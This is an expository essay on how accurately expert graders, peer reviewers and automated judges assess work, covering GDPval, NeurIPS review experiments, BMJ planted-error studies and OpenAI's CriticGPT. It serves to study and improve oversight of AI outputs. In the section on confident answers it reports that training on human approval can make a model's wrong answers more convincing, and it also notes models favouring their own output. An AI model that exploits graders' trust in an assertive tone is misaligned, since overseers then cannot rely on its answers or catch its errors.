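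OpenAI also had other experts from the same occupations re-examine tasks where GPT-5 had lost to the human. They rated GPT-5's work bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and acceptable but weaker roughly half the time. In the remaining 23% of ratings, they said that the original grader was wrong and GPT-5's work was better. The wording of this last category suggests that they knew the original verdict, which could have made them less willing to contradict it. Their view has no more authority than the original grader's, so the exercise shows how often specialists disagree but not who was right.

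### What graders noticed

In their written reasons for their choices, graders cited factual errors in only 2% to 3% of each model's deliverables. This is a minimum, because it counts only errors that a grader noticed and mentioned. A grader with about an hour may not recompute a spreadsheet that took a professional seven hours to build, and the comparison doesn't require them to.

The reasons are also hard to sort. The original October 2025 paper concluded that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. For the ICLR 2026 version, a language model sorted the reasons into more detailed categories, and failures to follow instructions affected about 10% of GPT-5's deliverables, compared with 6% for formatting. A developer who relied on the first analysis would have worked on formatting when failures to follow instructions were more common.

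Formatting influenced the graders' verdicts. A longer prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files, along with picking the best of four attempts, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in over half of GPT-5's PDFs. It also told the model to check that its work was correct and complete, so formatting may not explain the whole gain. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, points out that a model can win on neat presentation even if its content is no better, and that this advantage disappears in plain text. Claude Opus 4.1 led on every file type except plain text.

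Presentation is part of the job, and a client would care about it too. But because it affects the graders' choices, a win rate doesn't measure correctness. A panel that needs to know whether the figures in a valuation are right has to ask its graders that separately.

### The limits of blinding

OpenAI removed model names from the files to hide their source from graders. It did not change the style or content, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge could reveal the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

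Graders can be biased even if they don't recognize the particular model. Each comparison includes one human deliverable, and a grader who can tell which one it is can favour it out of loyalty to the profession or mark it down because they believe AI is more thorough. Three graders who all recognize the AI version may share the same prejudice, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

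Rewriting the deliverables in a neutral style would hide their origin but also remove some of the quality graders are supposed to judge. An easier precaution is to ask graders, after each verdict, which deliverable they think came from an AI system. If they guess right much more than half the time, the organiser can compare the verdicts of graders who guessed right with those of graders who guessed wrong.

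### Why an accuracy record is hard to build

If OpenAI had wanted to keep only its most accurate graders, as the ACE organisers did, it would have needed many items with known answers.

The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, estimates how many. It concerns reliability, the correlation between two rankings of the same people based on separate but equally long sets of questions. If a test has reliability r, a test n times as long has

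new reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula follows from treating a person's average score as skill plus luck, where the variance of luck is inversely proportional to the number of questions. A reliability of 0.38 means that the variance of luck is 0.62 / 0.38 = 1.63 times the variance of skill.

In ACE, where a season had about 130 questions, ordinary poll forecasters' ranks in one season had a correlation of 0.38 with their ranks in the next. With only 20 questions, the variance due to luck would be 6.5 times as large, or 10.6 times the variance due to skill. The reliability would then be 1 / (1 + 10.6), or about 0.09, and someone who finished ahead of 90% of the others could expect to finish ahead of only about 53% the next time.

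The table also shows the results if the correlation for the full pool, including the elites, is nearer to 0.65.

| Questions | Reliability if a season gives 0.38 | Reliability if a season gives 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 45 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 130 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 850 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

These figures assume that all questions are equally informative, that luck on one question is independent of luck on another, and that skill doesn't change, so any real change between seasons counts as luck. The 0.09 is somewhat too low because forecasters didn't answer every question in a season. If the typical forecaster answered 70 of the 130, the reliability of 20 answered questions would be about 0.15. Graders may also differ more than forecasters do, in which case a shorter record would be enough.

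A direct calculation for graders leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose one grader is right 80% of the time and another 85%, and each judges different items with known answers. For a test with the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of items that each must judge is

7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 900

The 7.85 comes from the two conventions, as (1.96 + 0.84)². The bracket adds the variances of the two graders' results, and the denominator is the squared difference between them. At an hour per item, each grader needs about 22 weeks of full-time work to grade 900 items.

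Having both graders judge the same items can reduce the number of items needed to compare them. If they judge different items, one may get an easier set. On the same items, difficulty affects both graders' scores, so it cancels out when the organiser subtracts one score from the other. The size of the reduction depends on how much their mistakes coincide.

| How the two graders' mistakes relate | Items each must judge |
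|---|---|
| Different items, or the same items with unrelated mistakes | 900 |
| Same items, correlation of 0.3 between being right | 630 |
| Same items, correlation of 0.5 between being right | 450 |
| Same items, and the weaker grader is never right when the stronger one is wrong | 150 |

The catch is that graders whose mistakes coincide are also the ones who add least to each other's judgment on a panel.

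GDPval could not have come close to these numbers. Seven models each attempted five tasks three times, which makes 105 AI deliverables per occupation. A grader who judged every deliverable would have far fewer than 450 verdicts, all about the same five requests. Repeated verdicts on one request are not independent, because a grader who misunderstands the request will probably make the same mistake each time.

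Identifying bad graders takes far fewer test items than ranking good ones. By the same formula, telling a 70% grader from a 90% grader takes about 60 items per grader, and telling a 60% grader from a 90% grader takes about 30. But testing 20 applicants per occupation on 60 items, at an hour per item and $40 an hour, would have cost OpenAI $48,000 per occupation and $2.1 million for all 44. That is about 27 times the low estimate for grading one model, which helps explain why OpenAI relied on résumés.

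A company that runs panels continually could test its graders gradually by mixing a few items with known answers into their normal work, and could drop the worst graders after a few months. A research team that assembles a panel for a single paper usually can't do this.

### Replacing preferences with checklists

Because specialist comparisons are expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric of criteria that specialists wrote and reviewed. It agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as within 5 percentage points of the rate at which human graders agreed with each other.

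That makes the automated grader look closer to the specialists than it probably was. If specialists are right 82% of the time and all mistakes are independent, an automated grader that agrees with them on 65.7% of items would be right 74% of the time, a gap of 8 points. The automated grader also agreed less with humans about the work of OpenAI's more capable models, consistent with evidence that language models favour their own output. OpenAI recommends human comparison and does not treat the automated grader as a full substitute.

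*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) scores models on 201 of the 220 tasks by how many rubric criteria they satisfy, and leaves out the win rate from the comparisons.

Agreement can be much higher when graders check specific criteria. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, applies GDPval's agreement measure to pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance. Its human raters agreed 99.8% of the time. About 66% of the criteria received a pass, so chance alone would produce about 55% agreement. The gap from GDPval's 71% comes mostly from the question graders were asked, since people who agree on whether a total is correct can still disagree on which of two reports they would rather send to a client.

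Checklists work less well for open-ended tasks. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders wrote their own rubrics for business cases, and the rubrics varied in length even though everyone had the same reference solutions. The correlation between automated and human scores was 0.54, which was about as close as independent human graders came to each other, but the scores still disagreed a lot on individual answers.

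OpenAI has since moved on to longer projects. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions GDPval v2, an internal benchmark of long workflows from real projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch to 17 November. Outsiders can examine the 220 public tasks from the original GDPval, but not the tasks in an internal benchmark. Longer projects also make specialist grading more expensive, since graders have more to read before each verdict.

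### Could generalists have replaced the specialists?

Every GDPval grader came from the occupation of the task they graded, so the study can't show whether a large group of generalists would have reached the same verdicts. OpenAI did use generalists earlier to check that new tasks met the project's requirements. A specialist then checked whether each task was realistic for its occupation.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) divided the work in a similar way. The study compared language models with experts who read 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. Three specialists judged each paper's evidence, while a clinician-scientist in training recorded facts such as its sample and publication details. The graders read published research rather than AI outputs, and the two kinds of grader answered different questions,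 so the study offers evidence about how to divide the work but doesn't test whether one kind of grader can replace the other.

The study shows how the choice of measure can make specialists seem to agree more than they did. At least two of the three gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34. Alpha corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, and works with more than two graders. At least two of three people must agree on any yes-or-no question, and on a question with four equally popular answers, at least two will match 62.5% of the time by chance. The researchers considered alpha too sensitive to single answers and designed their own measures. Having only three raters does make alpha sensitive to single answers, but it has the same effect on the results of a three-person panel.

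On the Human Dx cases, groups of doctors from other fields beat individual specialists, but those doctors were nearly as accurate as the specialists on their own. Whether generalists come that close on AI outputs probably depends on the occupation. Many educated people can tell whether a customer support reply answers the question, but few can tell whether an engineering drawing is safe.

If generalists were right 75% of the time on GDPval comparisons and erred independently, a majority of three would be right 84% of the time, slightly more often than a single specialist who was right 82% of the time. But each comparison would need three readings instead of one, and most of the cost of a reading is paying for the hour it takes, so the generalists would have to earn less than a third of the specialist's rate to be cheaper. If the generalists tended to make the same errors, their majority could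 easily be less accurate than the specialist.

A panel the size of GDPval's could test this. Generalists would grade the same deliverables as the specialists, and the organiser would compare how often each group agreed with a specialist outside it. Detecting a 5-point gap, such as 66% against 71%, takes about 1,350 comparisons per group, fewer than OpenAI collected for each model. The organiser would also need some items with known answers, because generalists who disagree with the specialists could be making mistakes or correcting them. Even a perfect grader would agree with a specialist who is right 82% of the time on only 82% of items.

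## What several experts find when they review the same long paper

Each GDPval grader chose the better of two pieces of work, which makes it hard to know what the grader noticed. Reviewers of a scientific paper list the faults they find, so researchers can check whether other experts find the same ones.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The manuscripts averaged 8,820 words, and most came with supplementary files and source code. The researchers collected the official reports of up to three human reviewers per paper and had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from these reviews, each working on papers in their own subfield.

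### From a review to a list of criticisms

The researchers analyzed each criticism of one aspect of a paper separately. They split the human reports into these criticisms by hand, guided by bullet points, paragraph breaks and words such as "First" and "Second". A human report contained 8.8 criticisms on average. The researchers limited AI reports to five criticisms each, and the average AI report contained 4.2.

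The scientists then rated each criticism on up to three questions.

1. Is it correct? The problem must exist in the paper, and the reviewer must state it clearly. Raters with any doubt had to answer no.
2. If it is correct, is it significant? The options were significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) and so minor that the reviewer should have left it out.
3. If it is correct and at least marginally significant, does the reviewer support it with enough evidence or reasoning?

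Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it gets the best answer to all three questions. Here, "useful" means fully positive, because these are the criticisms an author can use.

Correctness and usefulness should be rated separately because a reviewer can do well on one and poorly on the other. In an average paper, 92.3% of the best-rated human reviewer's criticisms were correct and 48.2% were useful, compared with 86.2% and 60.0% for GPT-5.2. The instructions explain some of this difference, since the researchers told the AI reviewers to raise only significant issues, while human reviewers also list typos. The AI reviews also followed a fixed format, so the scientists rating them could probably tell which reviews came from AI.

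### How much two reviews overlap

Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as the same if they were about the same problem in the same part of the paper. If one reviewer says a figure lacks error bars and another says its colours are hard to read, those are different criticisms of the same part.

Their first measure pairs every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another reviewer of the same paper, and gives the share of pairs that match. It was 3.4% for two human reviewers, 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer, and 20.9% for two different AI reviewers. (The paper's introduction gives 3.1% for humans, but that figure leaves out matching criticisms that also cite the same evidence.)

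These percentages look low partly because most pairs of criticisms could never match. Two reviewers who made the same nine criticisms would match on 9 of 81 pairs, or 11%. Two who made the same four would match on 4 of 16, or 25%. The AI reviewers wrote shorter lists, so the sixfold difference between 3.4% and 20.9% exaggerates how much more they repeat each other.

The second measure is the share of one human reviewer's criticisms that appear anywhere in somebody else's review. It is easier to apply to a panel.

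| Who else reviews the paper | Criticises the same part | Makes the same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| One other human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

A second human reviewer repeats only about a quarter of the first one's points. Biologists use this kind of overlap between two rounds of trapping to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same reasoning gives a rough idea of how many reviewers a long item needs. If reviewers work independently and all the possible criticisms of a paper are equally easy to find, the nine that each reviewer lists are about 26% of the total, so there are about 34 to find. Three reviewers would find 59% of them, five 78% and ten 95%. Some faults are harder to spot than others, so the true total is probably larger and the coverage lower.

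An AI judge, GPT-5.4, produced the overlap figures because there were too many pairs (65,704) to label by hand. Its labels matched human labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs, but none of those pairs came from two human reviewers. Correcting for the judge's error rate lowered the human overlap from 6.0% to 3.4%, with an uncertainty range of 0% to 7.7%. Human reviewers clearly repeat each other much less than AI reviewers do, but the exact human overlap is uncertain.

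Low overlap can also arise when reviewers notice the same problems but report different ones. A reviewer who has found one serious problem may not bother to list the rest. Journal editors also often pick reviewers with different expertise, which can reduce overlap further, and a panel can do the same.

### Merging lists and averaging scores

When each expert finds different faults, averaging their overall scores loses most of what they found. Suppose a paper would deserve 8 out of 10 if it were sound, and each serious fault should lower its score by two points. Three reviewers each find one serious fault, all different. Each gives the paper a 6, so the average is 6, but anyone who had read all three reports would give it a 2. In the ACE forecasting tournament, extremizing, which pushes the average forecast closer to 0 or 1, corrected for a similar loss. A panel can't tune that correction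 without items whose right answers are known, so it has to read the reports instead.

Kim and colleagues simulated panels of three on the 53 papers that had a full set of reviews. The table shows the average number of criticisms per paper. The middle column is the total minus the criticisms that were not fully positive.

| Panel | All criticisms | Useful | Useful and raised by one reviewer only |
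|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

With three human reviewers, 3.9 of the 11.2 useful criticisms were made by only one reviewer each. The other 7.3 overlap and amount to two to four separate points, depending on whether two or three reviewers made each one. An author therefore gets six to eight different useful points, and a panel that kept only those raised by at least two people would lose more than half of them.

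Agreement between reviewers is still some evidence that a criticism is useful. About 51% of the criticisms that more than one reviewer made were useful, compared with 34% of those that only one reviewer made. It makes sense to look at the repeated criticisms first, as long as somebody also looks at the rest.

A merged list takes work to use, because more than half of the human panel's criticisms were wrong, minor or poorly supported. Filtering the list with GPT-5.4 removed many of the weak ones, but it also cut the number of useful points that only one human had raised from 3.9 to 1.9 per paper. For now, a specialist probably has to do the sorting.

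### What a second AI reviewer adds

Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI reviewer did not worsen the result on the measure in the last column, and it gave authors fewer criticisms to read. No human reviewer had made about 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and the scientists rated 82% of those correct. Some came from tedious checks. For example, GPT-5.2 opened one paper's source code and showed that the text did not make clear how the authors had computed their central formula. The scientist who rated this criticism admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long.

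AI reviewers' points overlap, so a second or third AI reviewer adds less than an independent one would. If three AI reviewers each recovered 27.1% of a human's points independently, together they would recover 61%, but they recovered 46.3%. Three AIs produced roughly four or five different useful points per paper, compared with six to eight from three humans. The same problem of shared errors limits groups of doctors, and groups of AI models, in medical diagnosis.

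The study's design probably increased the overlap. All three models received the same prompt, with the same ranked criteria, and had to pick the five most important problems. Reviewers who can name only their top concerns are more likely to name the same ones. When the researchers let a newer model, GPT-5.4, list up to 15 problems instead of five, it averaged 7.4 criticisms, up from 3.6, and matched 42% of the useful human criticisms, up from 27%. A panel may gain more by asking one AI reviewer for a longer list, or by giving each model a different part of the paper to check, than by adding models that all receive the same instructions.

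### Why 84.7% agreement can mean a kappa of 0.12

Merging reviewers' lists leaves the difficult step of deciding which criticisms are correct. Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate the criticisms of 27 papers. On criticisms by human reviewers, the two scientists agreed about correctness 84.7% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.12.

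The published figures imply how the 568 human criticisms divided up.

| Verdicts of the two scientists | Criticisms |
|---|---|
| Both said correct | 470 |
| They disagreed | 87 |
| Both said incorrect | 11 |

Each scientist accepted about 90% of the criticisms on average, so two scientists would agree 82% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement rate, 84.7%, was only slightly higher. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 20% of the time.

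Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a statistic that assumes little agreement arises by chance when nearly all ratings fall into one category. It comes to 0.81 on the same data, which they describe as almost perfect agreement. AC1 is a fair summary of how often two scientists give a criticism the same label. But a panel that merges lists needs to know which few criticisms to throw out, and the scientists hardly agreed on those. It would be safer to discard a criticism only after a second specialist confirms the rejection.

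The scientists agreed more about the AI reviewers' criticisms, with a kappa of 0.47. When one scientist rejected an AI criticism, the other also rejected it about 54% of the time. Some AI mistakes were easy to confirm. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air pollution had ignored a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript described a correction for it over several lines.

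Agreement was lowest on significance, at 60% across the three levels. Experts who accept the same criticism often still disagree about how much it matters, and any overall score depends on that judgment.

### The same paper before two committees

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much the overall verdict on a paper depends on who reviews it. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, each normally made up of at least three reviewers and an area chair who oversaw their discussion. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs, analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported on the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

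| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, the last row would be about 75% to 77%. So the verdicts are better than chance, but different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kappa is roughly 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021.

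These verdicts already combined several people's judgments, and the committees had discussed them. For 24 papers in 2021, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Discussion did little to bring separate committees into agreement. The correlation between their average scores rose only from 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers conferred to 0.586 afterwards.

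Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model that splits each of about 6,000 scores from 2014 into the paper's shared quality, the reviewer's general leniency and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With leniency removed, about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion, so two reviewers' scores for the same papers should have a correlation of about 0.50.

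Averages of three reviewers should agree better than that, because averaging divides the variance of opinion by three. The expected correlation between two committees is then

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27 / 3) ≈ 0.75

The observed correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that committee members influenced each other during discussion, so the model wrongly attributed some of their agreement to the paper's shared quality. If so, agreement within a panel overstates how often another panel would reach the same verdict.

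Many of the disagreements were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go up or down a level, and counting those decisions as agreements lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% of papers to 16%. In a survey about papers on which the committees had disagreed, 48% of the answers from senior members described the paper as borderline. Others reported that one committee had found a serious problem the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof.

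A panel should also expect less consistency when it picks the best work. If NeurIPS 2021 had accepted only the papers chosen for talks or special attention, the two committees would have accepted 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar weakness in the 2014 process when they looked at citations seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, though higher scores did go with more citations among rejected ones. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones, although citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

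When the two committees disagreed, the 2021 organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw" such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. Four papers failed on those grounds after one committee had accepted them. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal and jointly set conditions for acceptance. This approach preserved each committee's most important finding, which an average score would have hidden.

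### When the only qualified graders have a stake

NeurIPS recruited more than 8,000 reviewers in 2021, but only a handful of people can judge some AI outputs in depth, and they may all have an interest in the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data have drifted from what a model can handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then graded the agents' papers as if for a conference.

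The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could assess the work in far more detail than an ordinary reviewer. They scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections, and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They knew an AI system had written the papers, they had answered the questions themselves by other methods, and they were co-authors of the study that reported the grades. Any of these could have affected their judgment. Each paper received only one expert review, so we can't tell how much another specialist would have disagreed. Kirgis and colleagues could cover only two papers because such a review takes days.

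Other evidence suggests the low scores weren't just due to the authors' bias. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. An AI reviewer that the agents consulted as they worked never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It also raised several of the authors' criticisms, including that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. The AI reviewer's rejections are only weak support, because both papers were poor and it may reject everything. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside AI tools, recommended accepting early drafts.

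The AI reviews also show a risk of merging findings into one list. They contained many of the faults the authors considered most damaging, but mixed them with numerous minor ones. The agents gave them all similar weight and mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A panel that merges its graders' findings therefore needs to mark which ones would invalidate the work.

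Sending AI-written papers to anonymous conference reviewers would remove the authors' stake, but a developer could submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each paper independently has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of ten gets in is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

A panel that depends on interested experts can ask them for specific faults and have outsiders check those. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on data drift, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work. Any machine-learning researcher could check whether the paper does this. An outsider would find it much harder to check the graders' view that the work was of limited interest.

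## How many deliberately inserted errors reviewers catch

Comparing two reviews of the same paper shows that experts find different faults, but it can't show how many faults they both miss. To count those, somebody has to know what is wrong with the paper before the review. The easiest way is to use planted errors, which are mistakes an experimenter inserts on purpose to count how many reviewers catch them. The BMJ, a general medical journal, tested its own reviewers this way in two experiments, and OpenAI later did the same with contractors who check code written by ChatGPT.

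### Two experiments at the BMJ

In the first experiment, published in *JAMA* in 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight errors into a paper that the BMJ was about to publish. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Reviewers commented on an average of two errors. Sixteen percent found none, and nobody found more than five. If every reviewer had had a one-in-four chance of catching each error, only about 10% would have found none, so some probably read less carefully than others.

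Godlee and her colleagues mainly tested whether anonymity affects reviews, by hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and asking some to sign their reports. Neither changed how many errors reviewers found, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1. Reviewers who didn't know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, although the margin of error includes no difference. A grading panel that hides which AI system wrote an answer may get fairer verdicts, but its graders probably won't find more mistakes.

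In the second, larger experiment, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of clinical trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. The trials covered topics such as medical records so that reviewers from any specialty could follow them. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, knowing the papers were part of a study.

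In a later, more detailed analysis by the same team, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomization, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, and were especially likely to miss errors in the study's context. A likely reason is that randomization is one of the first things anyone checks in a clinical trial, whereas noticing a problem with the context requires thinking about the wider subject.

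Real mistakes can be just as hard to see as planted ones. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarizes an editorial that cites a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, so the average reader found about two. A discrepancy here is something that cannot be true, whatever happened in the trial. In a group of 200 patients, for instance, each patient is 0.5% of the group, so a figure of 18.1% is impossible. Anybody can check that with a calculator, but few readers would think to do it.

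### Why the counts may be too low

A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. One reviewer in the first BMJ experiment later wrote to *Times Higher Education* that they had told the journal the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. This reviewer's score in the experiment was at most three errors out of eight.

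In the second experiment, reviewers without training found an average of only 2.13 major errors in the second paper, yet 76% recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right answer for such a poor paper. If three of these reviewers voted independently, the majority would reject it about 85% of the time. A majority vote works here because the paper has nine major errors, and finding any two or three of them is enough to turn a reviewer against it.

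Stopping early doesn't explain all the missed errors. In the 2008 analysis, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed the biased randomization, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. The second group had no reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors.

### What training changed

Schroter and colleagues tested whether training would help. After the first paper, they randomly assigned reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The table shows the results for the second paper, which reviewers received two or three months after the training, and for the third, which they received about six months after that.

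| Group | Major errors found, second paper | Recommended rejection, second paper | Major errors found, third paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 76% | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 84% | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 92% | 3.37 |

At first, training helped reviewers find up to one more of the nine errors. By the third paper the difference had shrunk, partly because untrained reviewers had improved, and it was no longer statistically significant. But about 80% of those who attended the workshop or received the package thought their reviews would get better.

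Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reached a similar conclusion from ten studies of training for reviewers. Training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors, and emails reminding them to check items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference.

If a day of training does so little, a panel has to find people who are already good at catching errors, and a CV isn't much help. According to *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, academic rank, formal research training and grant funding do not predict how good a reviewer will be, which agrees with the ACE tournament's findings on credentials. Long training in the right subject may be an exception. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites evidence that editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics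 or epidemiology, but those ratings don't measure how many errors the reviewers caught.

### Confident answers and factual errors

The experimenters created the errors in the BMJ papers by altering text somebody else had written, so nothing made those errors especially hard to question. A wrong answer from an AI system, however, may come in a tone that discourages doubt. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much that tone matters.

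Researchers had language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure of the subject. Crowdworkers, members of the public paid for small online tasks, then marked whether each answer contained factual errors. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates.

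Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the answer had a confident tone. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with no special tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false.

A separate test in the same study suggests why this happens. Crowdworkers sometimes saw an answer that belonged to a different question. They rightly marked it down for relevance, but they also rated it as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make an accurate answer false. They seem to have formed an overall impression that then influenced their other ratings. So although a panel should ask graders to rate factual accuracy separately, the answer's other qualities can still affect that rating.

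Overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Training a model on human approval rewards whatever graders like, so it can make the model's wrong answers more convincing.

The models behind these results are now outdated, and the crowdworkers had no particular knowledge of the subjects. The researchers who supplied the expert judgments also knew what they were testing. Specialists can be swayed by presentation too. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals received the same manuscript in one of two versions. The first reported that the treatment worked, and the second that it made no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the second version, gave its methods lower scores and were less likely to recommend it for publication.

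The reviewers in that experiment were judging identical methods in their own field, but only some had a reason to be suspicious. A specialist has the same reason to relax when an AI system's proof arrives at the expected theorem or its financial model produces a plausible total.

### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

OpenAI ran the planted-error experiment on AI outputs instead of medical papers. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors wrote an explanation of each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code without knowing what was wrong with it.

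The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code and look things up. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticize code, still caught substantially more of the bugs than the reviewers did.

McAleese and colleagues looked at the human reviews to find out why. The main reason was that contractors made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, such as how a particular Python library works, and some bugs were very hard to see. The researchers think some people could surely have beaten the models, but their contractors were a fair sample of those who graded ChatGPT's answers for training, so the experiment measured a typical panel rather than a selected one.

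The researchers then gave some contractors CriticGPT's comments to start from. These contractors' reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, they were no more complete but included fewer invented problems and trivial complaints. The assisted contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so their job changed from searching for bugs to judging the model's suggestions.

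Another test used answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem in one, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and 24% of the time decided that the problem seriously lowered its rating. Second contractors who saw no criticism rated such answers that badly only 6% of the time. This is good evidence that the first contractors had missed real errors, although some second contractors may have believed a mistaken criticism. The two percentages also may not cover comparable answers, since the 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT claimed a problem.

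The code was short, and the models of 2024 are several generations behind today's. AI systems now produce research proofs, which are much harder to check than short code. In 2026, the referees for First Proof caught a false lemma in a solution to the coin-flip problem, but the error was not planted, so nobody knows how many others they missed.

### Majority votes and single objections

If most reviewers miss most errors, the rule for combining their verdicts matters a great deal. For example, a panel of nine generalists might independently review AI-written proofs. Each has a 20% chance of spotting a hidden flaw, slightly below the rate in the first BMJ experiment, and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound proof.

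The chance that at least five of the nine spot the flaw is

126 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴ + 84 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8³ + 36 × 0.2⁷ × 0.8² + 9 × 0.2⁸ × 0.8 + 0.2⁹ ≈ 0.02

where 126, 84, 36 and 9 are the numbers of ways to choose five, six, seven or eight people from nine. So a majority vote catches the flaw about 2% of the time, ten times less often than a single generalist would. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. But the chance that at least one objects to a sound proof is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%.

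The panel could also choose a rule between these extremes.

| Objections needed to flag a proof | Flawed proofs flagged | Sound proofs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 61% |
| 2 | 56% | 23% |
| 3 | 26% | 5% |
| 5 (majority) | 2% | 0.1% |

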